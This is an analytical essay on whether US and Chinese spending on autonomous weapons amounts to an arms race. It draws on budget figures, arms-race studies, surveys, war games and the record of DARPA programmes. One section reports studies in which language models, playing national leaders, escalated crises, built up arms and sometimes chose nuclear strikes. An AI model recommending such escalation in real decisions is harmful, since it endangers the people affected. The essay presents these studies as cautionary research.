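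A fairer measure of growth comes from the Department of Defense's *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing*, where the Pentagon's acting comptroller said that spending on drones and counter-drone systems would triple. Bloomberg Government put the new total at $75 billion, so the old one must have been about $25 billion. If the Pentagon spread the $53.6 billion evenly over five years, the first year's total would be about $32 billion, a rise of nearly 30 per cent. This estimate is rough, but even the smaller rise is above Wallace's threshold.

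The request would also mostly pay for fielding weapons. Officials told reporters that the vast majority of the group's money would go toward applying existing technology, according to Newsmax's *Trump's $1.5 Trillion Defense Budget Includes $750 Billion for Ships, Jets* (2026). The argument for research as a hedge therefore cannot justify most of the request.

Congress had approved none of the 2027 money by 5 December 2026. The White House had put the $53.6 billion in a separate $350 billion bill that could pass the Senate by a simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation. That day, the White House budget director acknowledged that the bill would probably not pass, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. Democrats were due to take control of both chambers in January.

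The two committees that write the ordinary defence budget had offered much less. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reported that the House committee approved $1 billion for the group on a party-line vote, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* proposed an additional $3 billion. Even $1 billion would be more than four times what the group received in 2026.

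Emil Michael raised the possibility that the Pentagon could give up some expensive traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones, according to Freedberg (2026) in *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*. But the Senate Appropriations Committee complains in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had committed only half of its previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it.

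Wallace's test uses actual spending, so it excludes requests that Congress turns down. Such a request could still provoke a rival. A Chinese planner who read in April that the United States wanted $55 billion for autonomous warfare had to decide how to respond long before anyone knew whether Congress would approve the money.

### The Chinese half of the test

Identifying an arms race requires figures for both countries, but Chinese spending on autonomous weapons is secret. The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction* (2026) reports that some researchers think it is comparable to American spending. One of the few estimates based on documents came in 2021 from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which used Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 to estimate that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The records were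 incomplete and the estimate is now old, so it cannot give a growth rate. China's official defence budget has lately grown by about 7 per cent a year, which is between Wallace's normal rate and his threshold for a race. The budget leaves out some military spending and does not show how much goes to autonomy.

Evidence that each country is responding to the other is just as weak. In September 2025 China paraded drones designed to fly alongside fighter jets, and Pentagon officials concluded that their own programme was behind. According to The Indian Express, they pressed American companies to hurry, and Anduril began making a similar drone in Ohio three months ahead of schedule. The parade may have brought production forward by some months, but the programme already existed. The Air Force had picked Anduril's aircraft for development in 2024, and the company had announced the factory eight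 months before the parade.

American officials also give reasons that have little to do with Chinese autonomous weapons. At the budget briefing, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney pointed to drones fighting drones in Ukraine. Iran had recently shown that cheap drones can destroy expensive radars. A military that buys drones because it has seen them work might buy them even if no rival were doing so.

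Scharre still rejected the word "race" in October 2025, when he told Luisa Rodriguez that AI made up roughly 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. He preferred "adoption competition", arguing that the most important thing in a military revolution is working out how to use a technology, rather than getting it first or having the best version. His argument from AI's small share of the budget would be weaker if Congress granted the whole $53.6 billion, since that item alone would be 3.7 per cent of the 2027 budget. His argument about use would be unaffected, and it also undercuts the case for speed, because a country that buys early may buy a lot of equipment before it has learned how to fight with it.

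Other writers use looser standards. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) consider arms-race dynamics already observable, but they do not apply a spending test. By Wallace's standard, American spending on uncrewed systems is probably growing abnormally fast. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say whether China's is too, or how much of the growth in either country is a response to the other.

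The label matters partly because people who believe they are in a race may cut corners. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. Under pressure to keep to the schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival, and fear of a rival would add to such existing pressures.

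### Do arms races lead to war?

Wallace tested whether arms races make wars more likely. For 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965, he looked at both countries' military spending in the years before the dispute. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, but only 3 of the 71 that did not.

Other scholars soon found problems with the count. Wallace had split large wars into pairs of countries, so the two world wars supplied many of his cases. France against Germany and Britain against Germany counted as separate wars, although they were not independent. He had also multiplied the two countries' growth rates to get a single score, so a very fast build-up by one country could qualify as a race even if the other was hardly arming.

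When Paul Diehl reworked the analysis in 1983, most of the effect disappeared. He had combined the linked disputes and counted a race only if both countries had increased their military spending by an average of at least 8 per cent a year for three years.

| Study | Wars after disputes with an arms race | Wars after disputes without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
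| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |

Diehl's smaller difference is based on three wars, so one more or one fewer would change it a lot. The two studies do show that the answer depends heavily on how a researcher counts.

In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tried to settle the disagreement by using more disputes and several measures of arms build-ups. She found that disputes between major powers were more likely to end in war if both had been arming, but mainly before 1945. Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation, since they make war between major powers far more destructive. If that is the reason, the pre-1945 figures are a poor guide to relations between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons.

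Another problem is that all three studies started with disputes, so they would miss the cases in which arming worked by frightening both countries into avoiding disputes. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison addressed this in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) by starting with pairs of rival states from 1816 to 1993, whether or not they were in a dispute. They found that rivals in an arms race were more likely to get into disputes and more likely to go to war, which is evidence against the idea that building up weapons generally keeps the peace.

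A correlation between arms races and wars does not prove that the weapons cause the wars, because hostile countries are more likely both to arm and to fight. In an invented example, 100 pairs of countries are hostile and 100 are calm. Half the hostile pairs and a tenth of the calm pairs go to war, whether or not they have an arms race. If 80 of the hostile pairs and 10 of the calm pairs have arms races, there will be 41 wars among the 90 pairs that raced (46 per cent) and 19 among the 110 that did not (17 per cent). Racing appears to almost triple the risk of war, although it has no effect on that risk in this example.

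Gibler and colleagues removed some of this distortion by comparing rivals only with other rivals, but some rivalries are much more bitter than others. Rider, Findley and Diehl accounted for this in *Just Part of the Game?* (2011) and found that arms races were associated with war mainly in the later stages of long rivalries. By then, two countries may have fought over the same territory several times, and it is hard to separate the effect of their weapons from that of their grievances.

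These studies compare mutual build-ups with all other cases, including those in which neither country armed. Even a perfect estimate from them would therefore offer little guidance to an official who is sure that China will build autonomous weapons anyway. It would be more useful to an official who thinks China might still hold back.

They also measure total military spending, which may have little to do with the effect of autonomy. A software update that lets existing drones choose their own targets could alter a crisis without appearing in any of these data.

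### How a rival's weapon changes opinion

Pointing to a rival's weapons is persuasive, whether or not the argument is sound. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, polled 1,000 Americans in 2013 and found that 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, then an academic, suspected that such polls were misleading because they mentioned the weapons without any context. *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) reports his two survey experiments, in which different groups of Americans read different descriptions of the situation.

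In a survey experiment by Horowitz, people were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. They were also much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops. Horowitz assigned the descriptions at random, so their wording, rather than differences between the people, explains the change.

A 2018 Brookings Institution poll suggests how large the shift can be. Of 2,000 adult internet users, 30 per cent said the United States should develop AI for warfare and 39 per cent said it should not. When they were asked whether it should do so if adversaries were already developing such technology, 45 per cent said yes and 25 per cent said no. Among those with an opinion, a majority was therefore opposed until a rival was mentioned, and in favour afterwards. The design was weaker than Horowitz's, since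 the same people answered both questions and may have taken the second as a hint. "AI for warfare" also covers far more than weapons that choose their own targets.

An official who wants money for a programme therefore has a good reason to mention a rival's, however weak the evidence for it. The surveys also present the rival's programme as fact, whereas officials seldom have more than fragments of intelligence. In a fuller test of the argument, some respondents would be told that an American programme might hasten the rival's, or that jammers would give similar protection for the same money, and support might then fall again.

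Military officers know more about weapons than the public does, and they will have to use them. Paul Lushenko, an American army officer and scholar, surveyed officers studying at the Army and Naval war colleges, who are likely to include future generals and admirals. He described a "trust paradox", in which officers supported the use of AI-enabled weapons that they did not fully trust. One possible reason is that they expect an enemy to have such weapons, and another is that they are used to working with whatever equipment the service provides. Either way, this is worrying, because the surveys suggest that officers' distrust of a weapon may not slow its adoption.

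### Autonomy in a simulated crisis

No two countries have yet faced a crisis in which both relied heavily on autonomous weapons, so researchers have had to simulate one. For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran a war game set in East Asia. Human players commanded forces with many autonomous systems and could decide how much freedom to give them.

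The players used those settings to signal resolve by giving their machines more freedom. This was risky because the machines then reacted faster than people could, and the conflict escalated without anyone intending it. Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, since a country that puts its own people in danger shows that it is committed. If they are right, a large force of autonomous weapons might be a poor deterrent even if it fights well.

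This was a single game, and different players might have behaved differently. It is useful because it revealed a way war could start that planners could otherwise overlook, but it can't be used to estimate how often real crises would unfold that way.

Other games point to a calming effect. In political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), national security professionals played through the same crisis with one detail changed, which allows a fairer comparison than a single game. Players retaliated less severely when an enemy shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. The drones were remotely piloted, but players held back because no one had died, which would also be true if an autonomous drone were shot down. The two results are compatible, because losing machines may calm a crisis even if machines that shoot back on their own inflame it.

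More recent games replace the human players with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had each of five models of the time control all eight countries in an invented world for 14 simulated days. The countries could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Each model played ten games from each of three starting situations, one of which had no attack under way, for a total of 150 games.

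Every model built up its armed forces in every situation, although they could choose to disarm and the rules rewarded disarmament with greater political stability. GPT-3.5 was the most aggressive of the models with safety training. In the games that began peacefully, its average escalation score, which gives more weight to more violent actions, rose from about 10 to 26, and about 0.2 per cent of its actions were nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7 per cent of its actions.

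Rivera and colleagues call the build-up a sign of arms-race dynamics. It could equally mean that the models arm regardless of what other countries do. To tell which, a researcher would have to run games in which rivals arm and games in which they do not, and compare the models' behavior. This would measure the effect of provocation, at least among language models. Rivera and colleagues also built some of the conflict into the game by giving some countries a wish to change the world order and others a wish to preserve it. They present the results as an illustration rather than a full assessment of the risk.

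Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have not reliably recommended less escalation. In 2025 Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at CSIS, a Washington research institute, tested seven newer models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recommended significantly less escalation than Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model. Most of the models also recommended more restraint when advising China and Russia than when advising the United States and Britain. A government that took advice from such a model would be exposed to this bias and might never notice it.

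Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a harsher test in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the 21 games. Threats provoked counter-threats more often than they made the opponent back down, and no model chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline. Planners who accept Heilmeier's warning that the first battle might be the last face a similar deadline.

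The models had nothing to lose, however, and Payne built the games around nuclear crises, so the 95 per cent rate is almost no guide to how real governments would behave. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people more directly by giving the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. Their choices were broadly similar, but the models could be more aggressive, and telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. The models are therefore poor substitutes for human leaders, whose characters can decide the outcome of a crisis.

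Games with human players have limits too. Players know that nobody will die and that the game will be over by evening, so they may take risks that a president would not. They may also behave well because colleagues are watching. All the games with language models concern software that advises or replaces a head of government, rather than a drone that picks out a tank. Their results are a reason to keep such software away from decisions about war, but they are much weaker evidence on whether to build the drone before a rival does.

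## What the autonomy programmes produced

DARPA has funded research on self-steering machines for decades, and its record is a more direct test than war games of the claim that early research prevents surprise. Research can protect a country by giving its troops a weapon, showing them how to counter that weapon if an enemy has it, or helping analysts judge what a rival is doing. A programme that never produces a weapon may still provide one of the other benefits.

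### Strategic Computing and the Japanese threat

In October 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing, a programme to create computers that could see, understand speech and reason. *Strategic Computing* (1983), the public plan, presents it as a defence against "massed forces", which at the time meant above all the Soviet army. The agency complained that existing computers could not adapt when an enemy did something new. In a recent war, groups of four aircraft had flown towards a radar close together and then split up in four directions. The radar's computer kept tracking the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Programmers had to write a correction at home and have it flown out to the radars, which took several days.

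Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, describes a disagreement within the agency over how to run the Strategic Computing programme. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office and conceived the programme, wanted to fund promising research and see what uses it made possible. Robert Cooper, the director, wanted demonstrations that would force researchers to deliver and would appeal to Congress and the armed services. Cooper got three: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million on the programme in its first five years.

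Concern about Japan did a great deal to sell the programme, although the plan's chapter on the military challenge does not mention the country. In 1981 the Japanese government had announced its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could reason and work out what their users wanted. Edward Feigenbaum, an American AI researcher, warned Congress that Japan was about to take over a technology invented in the United States. A senior congressional aide told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the danger, and recommended spending substantially more than the $50 million the agency had requested for the first year.

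Cooper and Kahn had gone to Japan to see for themselves. According to Roland and Shiman, the two men thought the Japanese were far behind the United States and on the wrong path, but they were willing to use the threat if it helped. Kahn's 1982 proposal cited Japanese competition to justify the scale of the spending. Cooper later admitted that he had used Japan "unabashedly" in private conversations with members of Congress. The opinion surveys suggest that hearing about a rival's programme makes people more willing to support an American one, and Cooper relied on the same reaction.

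### The three demonstrations

The land vehicle had the hardest task. DARPA wanted it to travel up to 50 kilometres across country on reconnaissance, planning its route from a digital map and reaching speeds of 60 kilometres an hour. The agency estimated that the vision system would need 10 billion to 100 billion instructions a second, while the most powerful conventional computers managed 30 million to 40 million. Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the contract in August 1984 and built an eight-wheeled, box-shaped vehicle ten feet high, which followed a kilometre of paved road at walking pace in May 1985.

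Detecting the road proved much harder than anyone had expected. Shadows and asphalt patches interfered with detection, as did the low autumn sun glittering on pebbles in the road surface. One program worked only on flat ground, so the engineers needed others for hills and curves. By November 1987 the vehicle averaged 14 kilometres an hour and could steer around plastic rubbish bins. It had also crossed open country on a route it selected itself. But the Army had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle, and one officer complained that this one was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase.

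Roland and Shiman blame the demonstrations for part of the failure. Cooper had expected the demonstrations to pull new technology out of the laboratories, but engineers who faced a public test every few months chose proven parts over experimental ones.

The pilot's assistant was to combine five programs that applied rules taken from human experts. They would monitor the aircraft, assess threats, suggest tactics, revise the mission plan and manage communication with the pilot. In 1986 DARPA awarded $13.2 million to a team under Lockheed and $8.8 million to one under McDonnell Aircraft, and both companies added their own money. The work produced some useful components, but the project ended before either team had built the complete assistant DARPA had described.

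The naval system did best. The Navy set up a test site near the operations room of its Pacific headquarters and fed it the same data the staff received. Officers tried each version and told the developers what to change. By 1987 a program that tracked the readiness of ships could do in 90 minutes what normally took the staff 15 hours. A second system went to sea on the aircraft carrier Carl Vinson, where it assessed threats and recommended responses, though too slowly to keep up with events. Both systems advised people and did not fire weapons.

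DARPA came closer to an autonomous weapon in 1986, when it added a project on "smart weapons". It hired seven teams to design an aircraft that would fly deep into enemy territory by itself and release bombs, some of which could find their own targets. Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing proved unable to produce the killer robots that critics had feared from the start.

By 1993 the programme had cost $1 billion and had not achieved the machine intelligence it promised. DARPA had quietly changed the goal to faster computers for scientific problems, and Congress never asked for a full accounting. The money helped produce powerful parallel computers and better speech recognition. It also paid for software that the military used to plan transport in the 1991 Gulf War. Some people said this software repaid everything the programme had spent on AI, which is hard to check. The American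 military did benefit from this work, but most of it would have been of little use to troops facing an enemy's autonomous weapon in 1993.

### What became of the Fifth Generation

The Japanese project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost 54 billion yen, or about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). DARPA spent more than twice as much on its programme. *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* (Watkins) reproduces a June 1992 New York Times report, which said that the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. The project trained many engineers, but it was committed from 1982 to a technical approach that the rest of the industry had left behind by 1992.

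The surprise that Congress feared therefore never came. DARPA's programme did little to prevent it, because the Japanese project failed for reasons of its own. Roland and Shiman find that the American lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade, but they attribute this to many programmes and companies. Japan was also an ally, so the military danger was that American forces might come to depend on Japanese components, rather than that they would face Japanese robots in battle.

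Both governments had funded a technology before it was ready. If each had taken the other's spending as proof that success was near, both could have kept raising their budgets for years without getting any closer to a thinking machine.

### Driverless cars, ships and swarms

DARPA's later programmes had narrower goals and did better in tests. The table lists the public reason for each one and what the armed forces received from it.

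| Programme | Need | Technical goal | What reached the forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicle races, 2004–2007 | Keeping troops out of dangerous vehicles | Cross a desert, then drive in traffic, without human help | No combat vehicle, though the methods spread widely |
| Sea Hunter, from 2010 | Quiet diesel-electric submarines | Follow a submarine for weeks or months without a crew | Two experimental ships |
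| CODE, 2014–2019 | Jamming that cuts drones off from their operators | Drones that keep working as a team under one supervisor | Software for the Navy to develop further |
| OFFSET, 2017–2021 | Fighting in cities | Up to 250 small flying and ground robots supporting infantry | No publicly known system |
| Air Combat Evolution, from 2019 | Pilots' distrust of automation | Software that can dogfight safely in a real aircraft | Methods and experience, but no weapon |
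| Defiant, from 2020 | The cost of building ships around a crew | A ship with no provision for people on board | One demonstration ship |

The needs DARPA was trying to meet would have existed even if no other country had been working on autonomy. This makes the programmes easier to justify, since their value did not depend on guessing what China or Russia would build. It also means their successes are not evidence that a country must match a weapon it expects a rival to have.

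In 2000 Congress set a target for a third of the Army's new ground combat vehicles to be uncrewed by 2015. To help meet it, DARPA offered a $1 million prize for an uncrewed vehicle that could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. In the first race, in March 2004, Carnegie Mellon University's vehicle went the farthest of the 15 entrants, but it got stuck on an embankment after a little over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize for a second race in October 2005. Five vehicles completed the 132-mile course, and Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours. In 2007 six vehicles finished a course through mock city streets, where they had to obey traffic rules and avoid other cars.

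Better sensors and learning software accounted for much of the improvement. Stanford's car used lasers to find smooth ground a short distance ahead. Its software recorded how that ground looked on camera and searched for the same appearance farther away, which let the car detect smooth ground far enough ahead to drive fast. Because the software kept updating its model of what a road looked like, it could handle the kinds of changes in light and surface that had defeated Martin Marietta's engineers.

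In the 1980s, DARPA had paid Carnegie Mellon to build a test van alongside the more prominent Army vehicle. William Whittaker, whose laboratory fitted out the van, later led the university's racing team. Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams for its self-driving car project. The research thus helped to create a civilian industry, but the 2015 target for combat vehicles was not met.

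Sea Hunter, a 132-foot uncrewed ship, first sailed in 2016. It cost roughly $20 million to build, and officials expected it to cost $15,000 to $20,000 a day to run, compared with about $700,000 for a destroyer. It later travelled from California to Hawaii and back with almost no human help. In 2023 the Navy sent it to the western Pacific with three other uncrewed ships for exercises. By then the Navy had spent several years learning how such ships might fit into a fleet, but it was still experimenting. Defiant, which DARPA christened in August 2025, was designed without bunks, walkways or anything else a crew would need, to make it simpler and let it spend longer at sea without maintenance.

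CODE and OFFSET dealt with drones in groups. In CODE's tests in the Arizona desert, a commander gave several drones a mission and engineers then cut their communications. The drones continued with the commander's plan and adjusted to threats that appeared on the way. In OFFSET, an operator chose a task, such as surrounding a building, and software divided the work among the robots. By the end of the programme, one person had directed a swarm of 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones. These results were impressive, but they came from test ranges, where people made little effort to find new ways of confusing the machines.

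### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

DARPA began Air Combat Evolution because it thought pilots would not let software handle part of a battle until they trusted it. The programme started with dogfights, in which two aircraft manoeuvre at close range to shoot each other down. Dogfights have clear rules and an obvious winner, so they suit reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error.

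The software starts out flying a simulated aircraft almost at random. It gains points for getting behind its opponent and scoring hits, and loses points for being hit or crashing. After each batch of fights, an algorithm adjusts the software so that moves that led to more points become more likely. The software also fights other versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Heron Systems, a small American company, said its program had gone through about four billion simulations, the equivalent of at least 12 years of flying.

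In August 2020 Heron's program beat seven other teams' programs and then defeated an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, all in simulation. The conditions favoured the program, which was always given its opponent's exact position, information no real pilot has. It also won many fights by flying straight at the other aircraft and firing, a tactic that Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision.

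A real aircraft never behaves exactly like a simulated one, and software trained by trial and error may have learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes. DARPA and the Air Force therefore moved the work to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can hand its controls to experimental software. Safety pilots sat in the cockpit and could take over. From December 2022 the team flew the software, compared the results with the simulator's predictions, corrected the errors and flew again. They also had to make the software obey the safety rules that human pilots follow in training. Over 21 flights they changed more than 100,000 lines of code.

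In September 2023 the X-62A fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at a combined speed of 1,200 miles an hour, and the safety pilots did not have to intervene. Officials did not disclose who won. The tests showed that learning software could fly a fighter safely in one difficult kind of manoeuvre. They are weaker evidence about air combat in general, which mostly involves missiles fired from long range at targets that may be hard to identify.

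The work moved closer to military use through a company rather than a finished weapon. Shield AI bought Heron in 2021, took part in the X-62A tests, and has since become a supplier of flight software for the Air Force's drone wingmen.

### Replicator

The Pentagon changed its approach in August 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to put thousands of uncrewed systems into service within two years. It was intended to counter China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains that the systems were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing many of them. The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion over two years. It gave the job to the Defense Innovation Unit, an office that buys from commercial companies, rather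 than to DARPA.

By the August 2025 deadline, troops had received hundreds of systems, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). T.S. Allen, who had run the first part of the programme, said that thousands more were on contract and still being produced, and called it "mission accomplished" (Aviation Today, 2025). The exact number is classified. Two months before the deadline, Pete Hegseth had told Congress of "enormous strides" towards fielding multiple thousands, according to Responsible Statecraft.

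Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into what went wrong. Officials selected some drones that were unfinished or existed only as concepts. One type of boat was unsuited to long missions. In exercises, software often failed to identify targets or to coordinate machines from different companies. A Pentagon analysis found that many systems would be vulnerable if an enemy jammed GPS and communications, as China probably would in a Pacific war.

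CODE had tackled these problems on the test range at least six years earlier. The Pentagon knew from this early research that drones could work together under jamming, but it had not built that ability into the drones it was buying, so it was not available when the Pentagon needed it quickly. In 2025 the Pentagon was still offering companies a $100 million prize for ways to direct and coordinate autonomous systems, West told a House subcommittee (*Prepared Remarks by Owen West*, 2026).

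Much of what Replicator bought could not choose targets on its own. Its best-known purchase was the Switchblade 600, whose operator picks the target. At about $100,000 each, the Switchblade was far more expensive than the small drones used in Ukraine, and it struggled against jamming.

Supporters say the programme's main purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys weapons, and that it succeeded (The Washington Times, 2025). There is some evidence for this. In February 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit began a $1.1 billion drone programme in which companies compete in four rounds and troops judge the results. But officials had promised thousands of systems by a certain date, and new purchasing methods would not have helped troops if war had come that August.

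### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved its work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026). Replicator had lacked steady funding and a permanent place in the department. The new group started under Special Operations Command, with less than two years to deliver a reliable fleet. In the summer of 2026, Hegseth placed it under another new office, which oversees uncrewed systems for the whole department.

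On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Navy Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that he justified it by saying the purchasing system could not keep up with the pace of technology. Owen West, the head of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, lead the preparations, which are called Project Agincourt. The command is due to be established by 1 October 2027.

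National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the project is still only a concept. The president can create a command without waiting for Congress, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the special purchasing powers Hegseth described may need a new law. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with less power to buy weapons.

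The plan is meant to close the gap between demonstration and use. It would put operators, engineers and money in one organisation, much as the Navy did on a small scale at its Pacific headquarters in the 1980s. West and Strasiser wrote in an October letter, quoted by MeriTalk, that the military would use results from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to buy in large numbers and which to drop. If they keep to that, a programme would have to prove itself before mass production, and rumours of a rival's weapon would not be enough. The letter does not say when the operational tests will start. Responsibility for mass-producing drones has also moved twice in about a year, and the new command could bring a third move. Each move makes it harder to learn from the previous attempt.

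### Weapons and the wait for them

Few of these programmes produced a weapon that troops received, and development has been slow. The Army now wants to field autonomous combat vehicles by fiscal 2028, about 44 years after Martin Marietta won its contract. Sea Hunter was still an experimental ship 13 years after its programme began.

The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile is an important exception. DARPA and the Navy began work on it in 2009, after the Pacific Fleet asked for a better way to attack ships from a distance. Air Force bombers were carrying it by the end of 2018. It can steer around defences and recognise the ship its operator chose, even when jamming cuts its communications. The engineers had an existing missile to adapt and a customer who wanted the result. The naval planning software of the 1980s also had a committed customer, but the Army's vehicle did not. On this evidence, how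 soon a weapon reaches troops depends more on whether a service wants it than on how early research began.

Starting early also has less value when civilian technology advances quickly. In 1983 DARPA thought a self-driving vehicle would need special computers far beyond anything on sale. About a decade later, Carnegie Mellon steered a Honda with an ordinary notebook computer. DARPA had helped pay for the people and ideas behind that car, so the early money was not wasted. But much of the computing power the car needed came from the commercial market and would have been available to a country that had waited.

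The public record could make DARPA look either worse or better than it is. Secret programmes may have produced autonomous weapons, just as the Air Force flew stealth aircraft for years before admitting they existed. But people also remember stealth and the Internet and forget the projects that failed. Roland and Shiman suggest that as many as 85 per cent of DARPA's attempts may fail. Even with a contract from the agency, they never got full access to its files, and they found better documents in the garages and attics of former employees. The failures of Strategic Computing are well known largely because Roland finished their history of the programme after the funding stopped, and most cancelled programmes have no such history.

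### Counters

There is less public evidence that the research produced defences against autonomous weapons. Most of the programmes described here were meant to build a capability, and their managers were not required to work out how to defeat it. DARPA funded defences separately. In 2021 its Mobile Force Protection project showed that small interceptor drones could bring down other drones by firing streamers into their propellers. Replicator's second phase, which the Pentagon announced in September 2024, also aimed to defeat small drones. Neither project required the United States to have built a swarm first.

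Testing one's own weapons can still reveal how to defeat someone else's. The finding that jamming would cripple many of Replicator's drones probably applies to foreign drones with similar electronics. In the simulated dogfights of 2020, the human pilot changed tactics as he learned how the software fought, and survived longer in the final round. Both examples support building prototypes and attacking them. A few dozen drones would have revealed the weakness to jamming, so this benefit does not justify buying thousands.

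Militaries have good reason to hide their best counters, since an enemy who knows about them can work around them. The lack of public examples is therefore weaker evidence that none exist than it is for weapons, which are hard to hide once many troops have them.

### Understanding rivals

Heilmeier wanted to get to a technology first mainly because people who have done similar work are better at interpreting a rival's. For example, Cooper and Kahn, who knew the field, went to Japan and judged correctly that the Fifth Generation project was not much of a threat, while members of Congress, who had to rely on warnings from others, got it wrong. However, the historians interviewed Cooper after the project had failed, when it was easy to remember having doubted it.

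The episode also shows that understanding a rival's project may do little to restrain spending. The officials who understood it wanted money for their own programme, and the threat was more useful to them than their doubts about it. Expert knowledge of a rival can restrain spending only if it reaches somebody who does not benefit from the alarm. DARPA's managers are poorly placed to act as that check, because the people best able to assess a foreign project are often those who would receive the money to compete with it.

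Failed research can also be informative. After 1988, American engineers knew from experience how hard it was to make a vehicle detect a road, so they would have had good reason to doubt reports of a foreign robot tank. But such knowledge can go out of date quickly. An analyst who watched every vehicle fail in the desert in March 2004 might reasonably have concluded that driverless vehicles were many years away, yet five finished a desert course nineteen months later.

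## Forecasts of surprise compared with what happened in war

An analyst who dismissed driverless vehicles in 2004 would have repeated an old mistake. George Heilmeier recalled in a 1976 Air University Review article that Friedrich Engels thought in 1878 that weapons were so nearly perfect that no further advance could revolutionise war. Within forty years, armies were fighting with aircraft, tanks, poison gas and radio.

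Such mistakes matter because the case for developing weapons early assumes that an agency can tell which surprises to prepare for. It also assumes that being surprised does great harm. Past forecasts test the first assumption, and the wars in Ukraine and Iran test the second.

### Heilmeier's ten areas

Heilmeier gave two more examples of poor foresight. A 1937 American study, *Technological Trends and National Policy*, missed nine systems that were in use by 1957, including radar, jet engines, helicopters, computers and nuclear weapons. A 1945 study led by the engineer Theodore von Kármán missed intercontinental missiles, human spaceflight and solid-state electronics, which all arrived within about 15 years. The forecasters lacked information as well as imagination. British engineers had working radar in 1937 and ran a jet engine that April, but radar was secret and few people knew about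 the engine.

Heilmeier concluded that engineers overestimate what they can do soon and underestimate what they will do eventually. He then named ten areas where a surprise might be critical or even decisive. The table compares them with the public record. The scoring is rough, and information about secret programmes could change it.

| Area named in 1976 | Public record by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Protecting satellites and destroying enemy ones precisely | Partly. Four countries have destroyed their own satellites in tests, but protection is weak |
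| Tracking quiet submarines at long range | No sign that anyone can do it reliably |
| Undersea craft that operate like remotely piloted aircraft | Yes, though communicating under water is still hard |
| Air defence without radar | Partly. Ukraine listens for drones with microphones but still needs radar |
| Weapons that find and destroy tanks or missile sites unaided | Yes for radars by the early 1990s, and slowly for other targets |
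| Electronic warfare that counters an unfamiliar threat on the spot | Partly. Much of it is still in development |
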